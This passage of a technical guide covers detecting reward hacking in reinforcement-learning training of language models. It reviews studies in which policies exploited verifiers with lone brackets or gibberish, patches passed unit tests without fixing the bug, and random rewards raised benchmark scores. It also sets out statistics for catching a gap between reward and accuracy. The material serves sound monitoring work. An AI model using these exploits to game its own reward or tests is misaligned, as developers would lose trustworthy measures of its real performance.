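They compared several verifiers. One used the matcher alone, and another added DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a general-purpose model. For a third, they fine-tuned that model on about 20,000 of its own verdicts, keeping only those that agreed with GPT-4o's. On the difficult answers that the matcher had rejected, fine-tuning raised the model's precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall (the share of correct answers that it accepted) from 0.49 to 0.62.

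With the fine-tuned verifier, the training reward and GPT-4o's score diverged after about 450 iterations. The reward surged, while GPT-4o's score eventually fell steeply, benchmark accuracy dropped, and training collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. With the matcher alone or the untrained 1.5B model, the two scores stayed close.

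The best checkpoint of the hacked run averaged 55.6% on six math benchmarks, against 55.0% with the matcher alone and 57.3% with the untrained model. The problem could not be detected from the best checkpoint's average, as in the runs of Cheng and colleagues. The fine-tuned verifier also failed on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, also a math dataset, the scores had diverged by step 400. On WebInstruct-Verified, which covers general science, they diverged after about 200 steps and the gap reached roughly 0.2.

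GPT-4o wasn't entirely independent, because the fine-tuned verifier had been trained on GPT-4o's labels. If the verifier had learned GPT-4o's errors from those labels, the comparison could have hidden the exploitation. The comparison still showed it in this case, but testers would do better to use different models to label the reward model's training data and to audit the reward model.

### Why static accuracy did not predict the failure

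Huang and colleagues then attacked the verifiers directly by pairing 471 problems with 13 kinds of trick answers, including empty symbols, gibberish and sentences claiming that the answer was correct. They also trained a policy with xVerify-3B-Ia, a judging model that outputs a verdict without writing any reasoning first.

| Judging model behind the matcher | Precision | Recall | Accepted empty symbols | Training run |
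|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 1.5B model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 23.6% | Stayed close to GPT-4o's score |
| Fine-tuned 1.5B model | 0.73 | 0.62 | 29.5% | Parted after about 450 iterations |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | Gap never exceeded 0.004 |

Static accuracy is a poor guide because it depends on the responses in the test set. Those responses were models' attempts to solve the problems, so hardly any would be a lone bracket. If one response in 10,000 is a lone bracket and the verifier accepts them all, its measured precision barely changes. But if a policy learns to output a lone bracket half the time, half its responses are wrong answers that receive full reward. The same applies to a learned reward model with a high score on a benchmark of ordinary solutions.

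Trick answers are a better test, but they don't establish whether a policy will exploit the reward model either. The untrained model accepted nearly a quarter of the empty symbols, yet the policy trained against it never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy wasn't strong enough to find the weakness, though it may also have missed it by chance. Determining whether exploitation occurred therefore requires checking the run itself.

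### Hidden tests that accept wrong programs

GPT-4o exposed the problem in these runs, but an independent measure can fail too. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often unit tests accept a wrong program. The audit covered 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where a model must fix a reported bug in a real Python project. Rajan showed an attacking model the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the official fix, and asked for patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the official fix on extra inputs written by a second model. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch gave different results from the official fix.

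| Attacking model | Hackable tasks | Difference on an input the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, official fix withheld (three runs) | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The stricter column matters because a patch can differ from the official fix and still be a valid repair. The last row is closest to training, where the policy doesn't see the official fix. One of the successful patches set the required connection variables only for the exact file names that appeared in the test.

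These attacks show what can pass the tests, which may be more than a policy would discover. Rajan also looked at solutions that developers had already used as training data because they passed their tests. Among 873 patches that differed from the official fix, 19.4% gave different results on a case that the bug report described. A reviewing model labeled 6.9% as wrong fixes, but no person checked these labels.

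Adding tests can help, but the new tests need checking too. The official fix failed 65 of the 105 tests that a language model wrote to block known exploits, so those tests would have rejected correct work. Running a test was also more reliable than asking a judging model whether it blocked an exploit. Across four versions of the repair procedure, 30 of the 61 positive verdicts that could be checked were wrong. A hidden test belongs in the independent measure only if the reference solution passes it, and it is most useful when at least one known wrong program fails it.

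### Benchmarks that improve under random rewards

Held-out accuracy can rise for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, randomly assigning each response a reward of 1 or 0. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewards for matching a wrong label raised it by 24.1. A similar gain during PPO therefore doesn't show that the reward model is sound. Random rewards usually failed to improve accuracy in two other model families, Llama3 and OLMo2.

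Part of the explanation may be habits the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, even though it can't run the code. Its answers that contained code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without code. During training with spurious rewards, the share of answers containing code rose from 65% to more than 90%.

Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping, which GRPO shares with PPO, favoured such habits. If a token has probability 0.85 and the clipping limit ε is 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to push the probability below 0.68 or above 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the upper limit has no effect, and random updates can push the token up more freely than down. A token at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so it gets no such advantage.

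Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame contamination, meaning that the benchmark problems had leaked into the model's original training data. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, LiveMathBench, Qwen reproduced none exactly. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady gains, while random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable improvement.

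Later work found that contamination does not fully explain the gains from random rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also obtained such gains in Llama and QwQ models, and derived bounds suggesting that clipping bias is too weak to provide a useful learning signal. They argue that random rewards harm a more accurate model less because it produces fewer wrong responses for them to reinforce.

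In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested that account by training two checkpoints of the same OLMo model on identical responses with identical random rewards. The problems were synthetic, so the answers couldn't have leaked. When the earlier checkpoint wrote the responses, the later one rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, while the earlier one never finished above 9.5%. Response quality can't explain the difference, since both learned from the same responses. The best run was far from typical, though, as the later checkpoint gained only 4.5 points on average over 16 runs.

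Contamination probably accounts for much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500. On AIME 2025, which was held after the models' training data ended, Shao and colleagues' weak and spurious rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. The OLMo results show that a clean benchmark isn't a complete safeguard. A tester should find or generate problems newer than the starting model, and repeat the partial-problem check on any older benchmark. A control run with random rewards, preferably with several seeds, shows how much improvement the training procedure can produce by itself.

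The comparison on training prompts is less vulnerable to contamination, since a high reward for a remembered correct answer is no error.

### A judge that shares the reward model's errors

A judging model and a reward model are both neural networks, often trained on similar text, so the same exploit may work on both. Suppose 30% of the responses at a late checkpoint are wrong answers that the reward model accepts. The gap between the two models' scores is 28.5 points if the judge accepts 5% of these answers, but only 6 points if it accepts 80%, and a tester might attribute the smaller gap to ordinary error.

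In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine frontier judging models were equivalent to about two independent votes, so adding judges helps less than their number suggests. The survey also reports that Llama-3-70B accepted responses consisting of a single symbol or a generic opening phrase 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o may therefore have accepted some of the brackets in the runs of Huang and colleagues. If so, the real gap was wider than the measured one.

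The kappa of 0.93 doesn't remove this worry, because people and GPT-4o had compared ordinary answers. A judge, like a verifier, can be accurate on ordinary answers and still accept exploits. The human check should therefore use responses from late in the run, particularly those with the highest training reward. Where exact answers or tests exist, the measure should include them, because a confident opening phrase doesn't affect a program that compares numbers.

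### When the result depends on the scorer

A tester can see how much the choice of measure matters by scoring the same saved responses in several ways. Fetanat (2026) did this in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after 4,000 steps of GRPO. He used Pass@32, the share of problems for which a scorer accepts at least one of 32 responses.

On 1,819 math problems, three rule-based scorers and two judging models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, all measured gains of between 28 and 33 points. Their estimates for any one checkpoint differed by at most 1.1 points.

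On 421 coding problems, the starting model scored 96.0% and 95.5% under the two judging models, which left little room to measure improvement. The measured gains were 0.24 to 1.43 points, or one to six problems. Two runs that differed only in their seed both gained 0.71 points under the larger judge, but gained 0.48 and 1.43 points under the smaller one. Fetanat concludes that the effect on code is unresolved. Scoring the starting model before training would have shown how little room there was.

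Fetanat had planned to run the programs too, but found four defects in the test software. It never called HumanEval's checking function, and it stored the tests for another benchmark as text without executing them. The analysis scripts counted a program as a full pass if it passed more than half its tests. A program could also return an object that compared as equal to any value. These defects could turn failures into passes, but not the reverse. Testing the software on a few programs known to be wrong would have exposed most of the defects.

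Disagreement between scorers can also come from the prompts. In a separate comparison on MBPP, the prompts didn't state the function name that the tests called, so correct programs that used other names failed. The larger judge scored untrained models more than 80 points above the test results, a gap that could be mistaken for extreme leniency. Adding the name raised Qwen's test result from 12.5% to 79.4% with 128 attempts per problem. On HumanEval, where the prompt gives the name, the judge was about 5 to 9 points above the tests.

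### How many problems to use

Even a perfect measure gives a noisy result on a small set of problems. If accuracy is p and the set has n problems with one response each, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 80% accuracy on HumanEval's 164 problems, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 164), or 3.1 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 74% to 86%. With 1,000 problems, the standard error is 1.3 points and the interval runs from 77.5% to 82.5%.

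Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, show how little a very small evaluation set can establish. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with PPO to write Python programs and evaluated each version on 20 prompts. The share of programs with valid syntax was 45% before PPO and 60% for the best PPO version, a difference of three programs. Treating the two results as independent samples, the standard error of that difference is about 16 points. The same PPO version was the only one to pass any tests, and its 5% pass rate represents one prompt. Sijwali and Saha call the work a pilot and say a proper evaluation needs at least a few hundred prompts.

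Their reward also had a flaw that such a small evaluation could easily miss. A program that runs and prints anything gets a function score of 0.6, even if it passes no tests. The reward gives function a weight of 0.6 and security a weight of 0.4, so a harmless program that prints one word receives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76 out of 1.

Comparing checkpoints on the same problems removes much of the noise. Some problems are hard for every checkpoint and others are easy for all of them, and neither kind contributes to the difference. Let g be the share of problems that only the later checkpoint solves, and l the share that only the earlier one solves. The change in accuracy is g − l, and its standard error is

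√((g + l − (g − l)²) / n)

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 77% because the later checkpoint solves 2% of the problems for the first time and fails on 5% that the earlier one solved.

| Number of problems | Standard error, different problems for each checkpoint | Standard error, same problems |
|---|---|---|
| 164 | 4.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points | 0.8 points |

With 1,000 shared problems, the 3-point fall is 3.6 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. With HumanEval's 164 problems, it is only about 1.5 standard errors, so HumanEval alone can't confirm a decline of this size, even with pairing. Detecting it 80% of the time at the 5% significance level takes about 600 shared problems, or about 2,900 per checkpoint if the checkpoints are tested on different problems.

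The check on training prompts is easier because the reward and the independent measure score the same responses, and serious exploitation produces a large gap between the two scores. If a verifier wrongly accepts 20% of 1,000 responses and makes no other errors, the gap is 20 points with a standard error of 1.3. With a learned reward model, the tester would instead track the average reward of the wrong answers.

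Sampling several responses per problem reduces the noise from the policy's own randomness, but not the noise from having few problems. Huang and colleagues averaged 32 responses per problem on AIME 2024. The test has only 30 problems, so a single problem can still move the result by up to 3.3 points.

Pairing also requires a record of which problems each checkpoint solved. Fetanat didn't save the judging models' verdicts for individual coding problems and so couldn't calculate a paired interval for gains of one to six problems.

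## Comparing reward with held-out accuracy across checkpoints

A tester who has an independent measure and enough problems can compare checkpoints across a run to see whether the reward model's errors have grown during training, which a single test of the finished policy can't show.

### What to decide before training

Before the run starts, the tester should write down how often to test, how large a gap between reward and accuracy will trigger an alarm, and what to do if that happens. A tester who picks the threshold after seeing the curves can usually find one that the run passes.

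The interval between checkpoints should be no longer than the amount of training the developer is willing to lose, since the developer may have to return to the previous checkpoint after an alarm. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), which covers math and code training with a method related to GRPO, reports running a validation test every 20 steps and, in most of its setups, saving a checkpoint every 50 or 100 steps. The main math runs for two of its three models saved no checkpoints, so nobody can later score those policies with a second measure.

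Another option is to space checkpoints by reward. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) selects the next saved checkpoint whose reward is at least δ higher than that of the last one selected. This gives a good spread of reward levels, but it skips any period in which the reward stalls or falls. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of GRPO on legal reasoning, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 44% between steps 15 and 30, while the reward barely moved, from −0.350 to −0.342. A fixed interval, with an extra checkpoint whenever the reward jumps, covers these periods as well as rapid rises in reward.

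At each checkpoint, the tester should:

1. draw 1,000 training prompts at random and have the policy answer each one once, with the sampling settings used in training;
2. score the responses with the reward model, before any KL deduction;
3. score the same responses with the independent measure;
4. repeat all of this on the held-out problems;
5. plot the training reward, the independent accuracy on training prompts and the held-out accuracy against the training step.

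The KL penalty grows as the policy drifts, so including it in the reward could hide a rise in the reward model's scores. The average reward in the training log is a poor substitute for a fresh sample, because the software may have selected the prompts. In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind*, for example, the policy answered 32 prompts per step and the software kept 16, using a filter that discards prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong.

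The threshold has to allow for repeated testing. With 20 checkpoints and an alarm at 2 standard errors, a run without exploitation has a 37% chance of at least one false alarm, if the checks are independent. Dividing a 5% error rate among the 20 checks raises the threshold to 2.8 standard errors. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, offers Holm's procedure, a slightly less strict correction, but it needs all the results, so it suits analysis after the run. During the run, a two-stage rule works better. If the gap reaches 2 standard errors, the tester draws 4,000 new responses from the same checkpoint, and training stops if the gap in the new sample exceeds 3 standard errors.

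A formal rule can also require two signals. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) dates the onset of hacking to the first step at which two smoothed signals both pass their thresholds: the gap between the training reward and a clean reward, and a measure of shortcut behavior. It applies 12 pairs of thresholds, fixed in advance, and takes the most frequent onset step. Testers can't use the second signal for an unknown exploit, because they need to know which shortcut to look for. Trying several thresholds is still worthwhile, because an onset date that moves by hundreds of steps when the threshold changes slightly is not very informative.

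### Reading the curves together

If all three curves rise, the policy is probably solving more problems. It may still have begun to exploit the reward model if reward is rising faster than accuracy. The reward model may also have contributed little to the held-out gain, as the experiments with random rewards showed.

Reward can rise while accuracy stalls for several reasons other than exploitation. The held-out set may leave little room for improvement, like the coding problems on which Fetanat's starting model already scored about 96%. The policy may be memorising its training prompts, in which case accuracy on those prompts will still rise. The scale of the reward may also have changed. In *MiniOpt* (2026), which trains small models to formulate and solve optimisation problems, one version of the reward settled at a noticeably higher value than the original, partly because of rescaling,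 but produced nearly the same accuracy. Those were separate runs, but changing the reward weights halfway through a run would cause the same kind of jump within one curve. If none of these explanations fits, the tester should check whether wrong answers are receiving higher rewards than before.

When the reward rises and accuracy falls, exploitation is the leading explanation. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes a search agent whose reward added points for correct answers to points for behavior such as citing evidence and following the format. Average held-out exact match fell from about 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1,000, by which time the training score had risen to about 0.50. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Doubling the length limit only delayed the collapse to step 1,416, so truncated answers were not the root cause. The hacking stopped when Verma changed the reward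 so that behavior earned points only to the extent that the answer was right, which supports exploitation as the cause. However, the agent answered factual questions rather than code or math problems, and its reward was a formula rather than a learned network.

The same pattern can result from poor transfer. In the code experiments of *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), reward and evaluation accuracy made most of their gains within about 500 to 1,000 steps. Yet one model, Nemotron-4B, ended with nearly all of its benchmark results below its base model's. Its pass@1 (the share of problems solved by a single generated program) fell 28.6% on APPS and 30.9% on Codeforces. The independent accuracy on training prompts can distinguish the two explanations, because it rises with the reward if the policy has learned something that doesn't transfer and lags behind the reward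 if the policy is exploiting the reward model.

A change in the evaluation can also look like a fall in accuracy. Verma recommends checking the sample size, decoding settings and answer extractor first, after seeing the order of results change when an evaluation grew from 36 questions to 500. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that changing only the evaluation's random seed shifted accuracy by up to 15 percentage points on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

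If all the curves fall, training has probably become unstable. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), which used PPO on dialogue, one of the rewards declined sharply during the first pass through the data. A variant in *P^2O* (2026) tracked the full method for most of training, then collapsed abruptly because it lacked one of the method's components. The software that generates responses can also cause a collapse. One run in *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* degenerated within about 60 steps when the researchers mixed short extra requests into the batches, while an otherwise identical run without those requests did not.

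Instability doesn't rule out exploitation, since hacked runs can also collapse. The checkpoints before the collapse can help distinguish the two cases. In Huang and colleagues' runs, the reward had already diverged from GPT-4o's score by then, whereas in an ordinary collapse the curves stay together until they drop.

### A warning before accuracy falls

The gap between reward and accuracy is easiest to interpret when the reward is an estimated probability that the response is correct. Suppose a tester scores 1,000 fresh training prompts at each of four checkpoints and gets these invented results:

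| Step | Average reward | Independent accuracy | Gap | Standard error | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.016 | 0.0 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.6 |
| 400 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.015 | 2.6 |
| 600 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.015 | 12.3 |

For response i, let r_i be the reward and let c_i be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The gap is the average of the differences

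d_i = r_i − c_i

and its standard error is the standard deviation of the d_i divided by √n. A tester who has only the averages can approximate it with the standard error of the accuracy. At step 400 this is √(0.64 × 0.36/1,000) = 0.0152, and 0.04/0.0152 is about 2.6.

The approximation is usually a little too large, which makes the test cautious. The variance of the differences is

Var(d) = Var(r) + Var(c) − 2 Cov(r, c)

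which is smaller than Var(c) as long as a response that scores 0.1 higher is, on average, more than 5 percentage points likelier to be correct. With a less informative reward, the true standard error is larger than the approximation, and the tester needs the individual differences.

At step 400, accuracy is 5 points higher than at step 200 and still rising, so a developer watching only that curve would continue training. But the gap already exceeds 2 standard errors, so the two-stage rule requires 4,000 new responses. If the gap is still 4 points in the larger sample, it is 5.3 standard errors, and training stops before accuracy falls.

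Even at step 600, accuracy gives a much weaker signal than the gap. Accuracy has dropped from 64% to 61%, but because each checkpoint uses different prompts, the standard error of that drop is 2.2 points. The drop is therefore only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be due to chance, while the gap is 12.3 standard errors.

The result of 2.6 standard errors is evidence that the reward is too high at step 400. It overstates the evidence that the reward has become less accurate since training began, because the gap of zero at step 0 is also an estimate. Allowing for that uncertainty raises the standard error to 0.022 and lowers the result to 1.8 standard errors. The tester can reduce this uncertainty by measuring the starting gap more precisely, which only has to be done once. With 10,000 responses at step 0, the step-400 result rises to 2.5 standard errors. Precision matters even more when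 the starting gap isn't zero, since only growth beyond that gap points to exploitation.

Testers who sample several responses per prompt shouldn't treat them as independent. They can average the d_i for each prompt, then compute the standard deviation across prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for clustered standard errors, and *evalci* gets the same kind of estimate by resampling whole groups of responses.

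Averaging neighbouring checkpoints also reduces noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared two training runs on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. With one response per problem, the runs differed by 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5 standard errors. Such an average responds late to a sudden change, so it is better for confirming a slow decline than for early warning. Wang also warns that a training curve shows only part of the noise. Every checkpoint answers the same problems, so the curve may be smooth even though a different set of problems would have given a different result.

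### When the reward has no probability scale

Scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model aren't probabilities, so the tester has to convert them before computing a gap, using the starting policy as a reference. This means taking a large sample of its responses, fitting a curve that predicts the probability of a correct answer from the score, such as

P(correct) = σ(α + β · r)

and keeping α and β fixed for the rest of the run. At a later checkpoint, the curve turns each score into a prediction. If the predictions average 0.73 and 61% of the answers are correct, the gap is 12 points. Because the scores aren't comparable across problems, the tester should use the same prompts at every checkpoint.

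The converted gap can miss exploitation if the reward model is weak. Suppose half the starting responses are correct, and the curve gives correct ones an average of 0.6 and wrong ones 0.4. If the policy improves to 75% correct without exploiting the reward model, the average prediction is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55, which is 20 points below the true accuracy. Wrong answers could then become much more overrated without the gap turning positive. The gap has the same weakness when the reward is already a probability. The tester should therefore also plot the average reward of wrong answers, which would stay at 0.4 in this example if there were no exploitation.

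Comparing scores within each prompt removes the effect of the reward scale. The tester samples eight responses per prompt, pairs every correct response with every wrong one, and records how often the correct response scores higher. Chance is 50%. A fall from 75% to 60% over a run would mean that the reward model is getting worse at ranking correct responses above wrong ones, which is what it was trained to do. However, prompts with only wrong responses contribute no pairs, so this measure misses prompts on which every response uses an exploit.

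Another option is to track the correlation between the training reward and true correctness. *Better Call Reward* does this with a rolling Pearson correlation over about 15,000 scored responses. The correlation stayed near zero, and often dipped below it, while the reward climbed. Accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. After training, the policy failed 141 questions it had previously answered correctly and newly solved only 4. A correlation near zero throughout suggests that the reward carried little information about correctness, which is a different failure from a policy gradually learning to exploit a good reward model.

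### PF-PPO and R²

R² measures how well the reward predicts correctness. *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used it in a study of PPO on code and math. The study's learned reward model was more reliable when it gave very high or very low scores than when it gave moderate ones. The paper proposed PF-PPO, which samples several responses to each prompt, ranks them by reward and trains on a selection. The "best-random" and "best-worst" versions both pick the top response half the time. Otherwise, best-random picks one of the others at random, and best-worst picks the bottom one.

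They trained a 6.7-billion-parameter coding model and compared PF-PPO with ordinary PPO and with a version of PPO that trains on all the sampled responses. These are their pass@1 results in percent:

| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, one response per prompt | 78.1 | 73.8 | 25.2 |
| PPO, all sampled responses | 80.2 | 75.0 | 29.8 |
| PF-PPO, best-random | 82.9 | 75.9 | 33.0 |
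| PF-PPO, best-worst | 82.4 | 76.2 | 30.4 |
| PF-PPO, best response only | 75.8 | 71.7 | 16.8 |

On HumanEval, PF-PPO and multi-sample PPO reached similar rewards, but PF-PPO solved more problems. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to PF-PPO over-optimising, or exploiting, the reward model less. The result fits that explanation, though they didn't report whether the multi-sample policy's wrong answers had become more overrated. The lead on HumanEval is also only four or five problems out of 164, which could be chance. The best-random and best-worst versions of PF-PPO both beat multi-sample PPO on all three benchmarks, which is somewhat more convincing.

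To compute R², one fits a straight line that predicts correctness from reward. If s_i is the actual score of response i, ŝ_i is the line's prediction and s̄ is the average score, then

R² = 1 − Σ(s_i − ŝ_i)² / Σ(s_i − s̄)²

An R² of 1 means the line predicts every score exactly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average. For a standard run without filtering, R² was 0.886 for the initial policy, 0.907 for one from mid-training and 0.876 for the final one. By this measure, the reward model was about as informative at the end of training as at the beginning.

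These values are much higher than they would be for individual responses, because Zhang and colleagues grouped responses with similar rewards and used each group's average as one data point. Suppose the reward is a perfectly calibrated probability, and equal numbers of responses score 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Of the responses that score 0.7, 70% are correct, but the reward can't predict which ones. The variance of correctness is 0.25, of which the reward accounts for 0.08, so R² for individual responses is 0.32. The five group averages lie exactly on the line, so R² for groups is 1. Averaging over larger groups removes more of the randomness in individual responses.

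R² can also miss exploitation. If the reward of every response rose by 0.2 and correctness stayed the same, the gap would grow by 20 points, but a newly fitted line would shift with the rewards and R² wouldn't change. A few exploiting responses could also go unnoticed in a group of mostly correct ones. A stable R² is therefore weak evidence against exploitation, and the tester still needs to check the gap.

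Some values differ between the paper's tables. The R² for the best-random filter applied to the initial policy is 0.922 in one table and 0.841 in another, and the HumanEval result for multi-sample PPO is 80.2% in one and 80.8% in the other. The second table also lists an R² of 0.782 for ordinary PPO and 0.886 for multi-sample PPO, although neither filters its responses and both start from the same policy. A different number of responses per group might explain that difference, but the other two look like errors. These discrepancies are about as large as the effects a reader would compare, so small differences in R² from this paper don't mean much.

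On Ape210K, a set of Chinese school math problems, ordinary PPO reached 84.1% accuracy with a learned reward model and 82.1% with a program that checked the final answer. Training against an imperfect learned reward model therefore doesn't have to end in worse accuracy than training against correct answers.

### Larger PPO runs at ByteDance

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on much larger policies, with about 25 and 150 billion parameters. The researchers, at ByteDance, trained them with PPO on math, code, creative writing and other tasks. In an initial run with several million prompts, the overall test score peaked near step 3,500 and then gradually declined. The policy had learned to include certain syntactic patterns that raised its reward without improving its answers.

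The reward took one of three forms, depending on the task. Verifiers, such as a sandbox that runs code, checked some answers directly. For other tasks, a generative reward model compared the response with a known correct solution. If there was no known solution, it compared the response with the best of several responses from the starting model, as chosen by an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model.

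The generative model scored each response from 0 to 1 relative to a reference. A score of 0.5 meant that the response was as good as the reference, not that it had a 50% chance of being correct. About 90% of the newly collected prompts received scores above 0.5, which would mean that the policy nearly always beat references chosen for their quality. Shen and colleagues read the responses and found that many of the high-scoring ones were hacked and worse than the references. Hacking was more frequent and severe at higher scores. For problems with a correct reference solution, a large share of scores above 0.5 should raise suspicion even without further measurement, since a response can't be more correct than a correct solution.

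The paper contradicts itself about math. One passage lists mathematics among the abilities that improved and then deteriorated, and a later one says that test scores for both coding and math "steadily improved throughout the training process". The plot that accompanies the first passage shows only the overall score, so it can't settle the matter. Another plot separates tasks by type of reward:

| Reward | How long test scores improved |
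|---|---|
| Verifiers | Throughout training |
| Generative reward model with correct solutions | Until about step 2,800 |
| Bradley-Terry model, or generative model without correct solutions | Until about step 2,100, then declined |

Most code tasks are in the first row and most math tasks are in the second. The plot therefore suggests that code improved steadily but math stopped improving around step 2,800. The plot doesn't separate math from other tasks with the same reward, so it is unclear whether math declined.

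Shen and colleagues conclude that verifiers resist hacking best, followed by the generative model with correct solutions, then the generative model without them. This order is plausible, but the comparison didn't control for the type of task. The verifiers scored code and the weakest rewards scored tasks such as creative writing, which could account for some of the difference. A stronger test would train on the same math problems with each reward in turn.

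If the two sets of curves come from comparable runs, the tasks with the weakest reward got worse for about 1,400 steps before the overall score began to fall, because gains on other tasks offset the losses. A developer training on a mixture of code and math should therefore compute the gap separately for each task and each type of reward.

### How choosing the best checkpoint hides a decline

Many papers report only the best checkpoint of a run. Zhang and colleagues went through their training prompts five times and reported the best of the five scores for each coding benchmark. If a policy scored 76%, 80%, 81%, 78% and 72% after successive passes, the table would list 81% and would not show the later 9-point drop. They plot HumanEval accuracy during training, but readers can't tell from the tables whether accuracy on the other benchmarks fell late in the run.

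Selection also makes the reported score too high. Suppose the true accuracy never changes and each checkpoint's measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best score among five checkpoints will then be 1.2 points too high on average, and the best among 40 will be 2.2 points too high. Shen and colleagues tested every 100 steps up to step 4,000 and chose the best of the 40 checkpoints.

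*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* measures how checkpoint selection affects scores in real math and code runs. Choosing the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark, as in the PF-PPO tables, raised scores by 1.7 to 2.0 points compared with using a checkpoint at a fixed step. It raised the baselines slightly more than the new methods, so it doesn't explain the paper's main result, but it did change several close rankings. The paper notes that most papers in the field don't report how they chose their checkpoints.

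An average over several checkpoints can also conceal a decline. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) reports an average over a window of ten checkpoints. The window starts as the last ten and, to reduce the influence of fluctuations, moves back one checkpoint at a time until its final success rate is no more than 2% below the mean of the preceding nine. But if a policy began to exploit its reward near the end of training and its success rate fell sharply, this rule would move the window back to before the fall.

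Choosing a checkpoint by its training reward is riskier still. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes doing this with the rewards on the samples the model is most uncertain about, because checkpoints from nearby steps can differ greatly in quality and testing them all takes a lot of compute. This may work when the reward is accurate, but if the policy has learned to exploit the reward model, the method could select the checkpoint that exploits it most.

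Deploying the best checkpoint is fine if the report also gives the last checkpoint's results and the full curves. The chosen checkpoint's score should come from problems that weren't used to choose it. Shen and colleagues partly did this by choosing checkpoints on one test set and comparing them again on a harder one. The larger model beat the baseline by 1.1 points on the first set and 1.4 on the harder one. The two sets shared some prompts, so the second comparison wasn't fully independent of the choice.

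## What response length shows and what it does not

Tracking response length takes no extra work, because the training software already counts the tokens in every response. Length is available at every step, whereas testers usually measure accuracy only at checkpoints. It also tends to change early, since the policy can lengthen its answers by making the token that ends a response less likely. Small shifts are easy to detect. If responses average 600 tokens with a standard deviation of 300, a shift of 40 tokens between two samples of 1,000 responses is about three standard errors.

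An increase in response length is hard to interpret. Responses may grow because the reward model scores long answers too highly, because longer reasoning solves more problems, or because of how the software averages the loss.

### Growth because the reward favours long answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on general questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and dialogue (RLCD). With a learned reward model, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

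They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what the answer says:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length, 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens earns 1, and one of 78 or 234 tokens earns 0.5. The table gives each trained policy's win rate against the starting model.

| Prompts | PPO with a reward model | PPO with the length formula |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% |
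| Stack | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% |

The judges were language models simulating human preferences, and they may have favoured long answers, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the policy trained for length averaged 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. Training for length must therefore have changed something about the answers besides their length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty helped by discouraging repetitive filler. Without the penalty, answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%.

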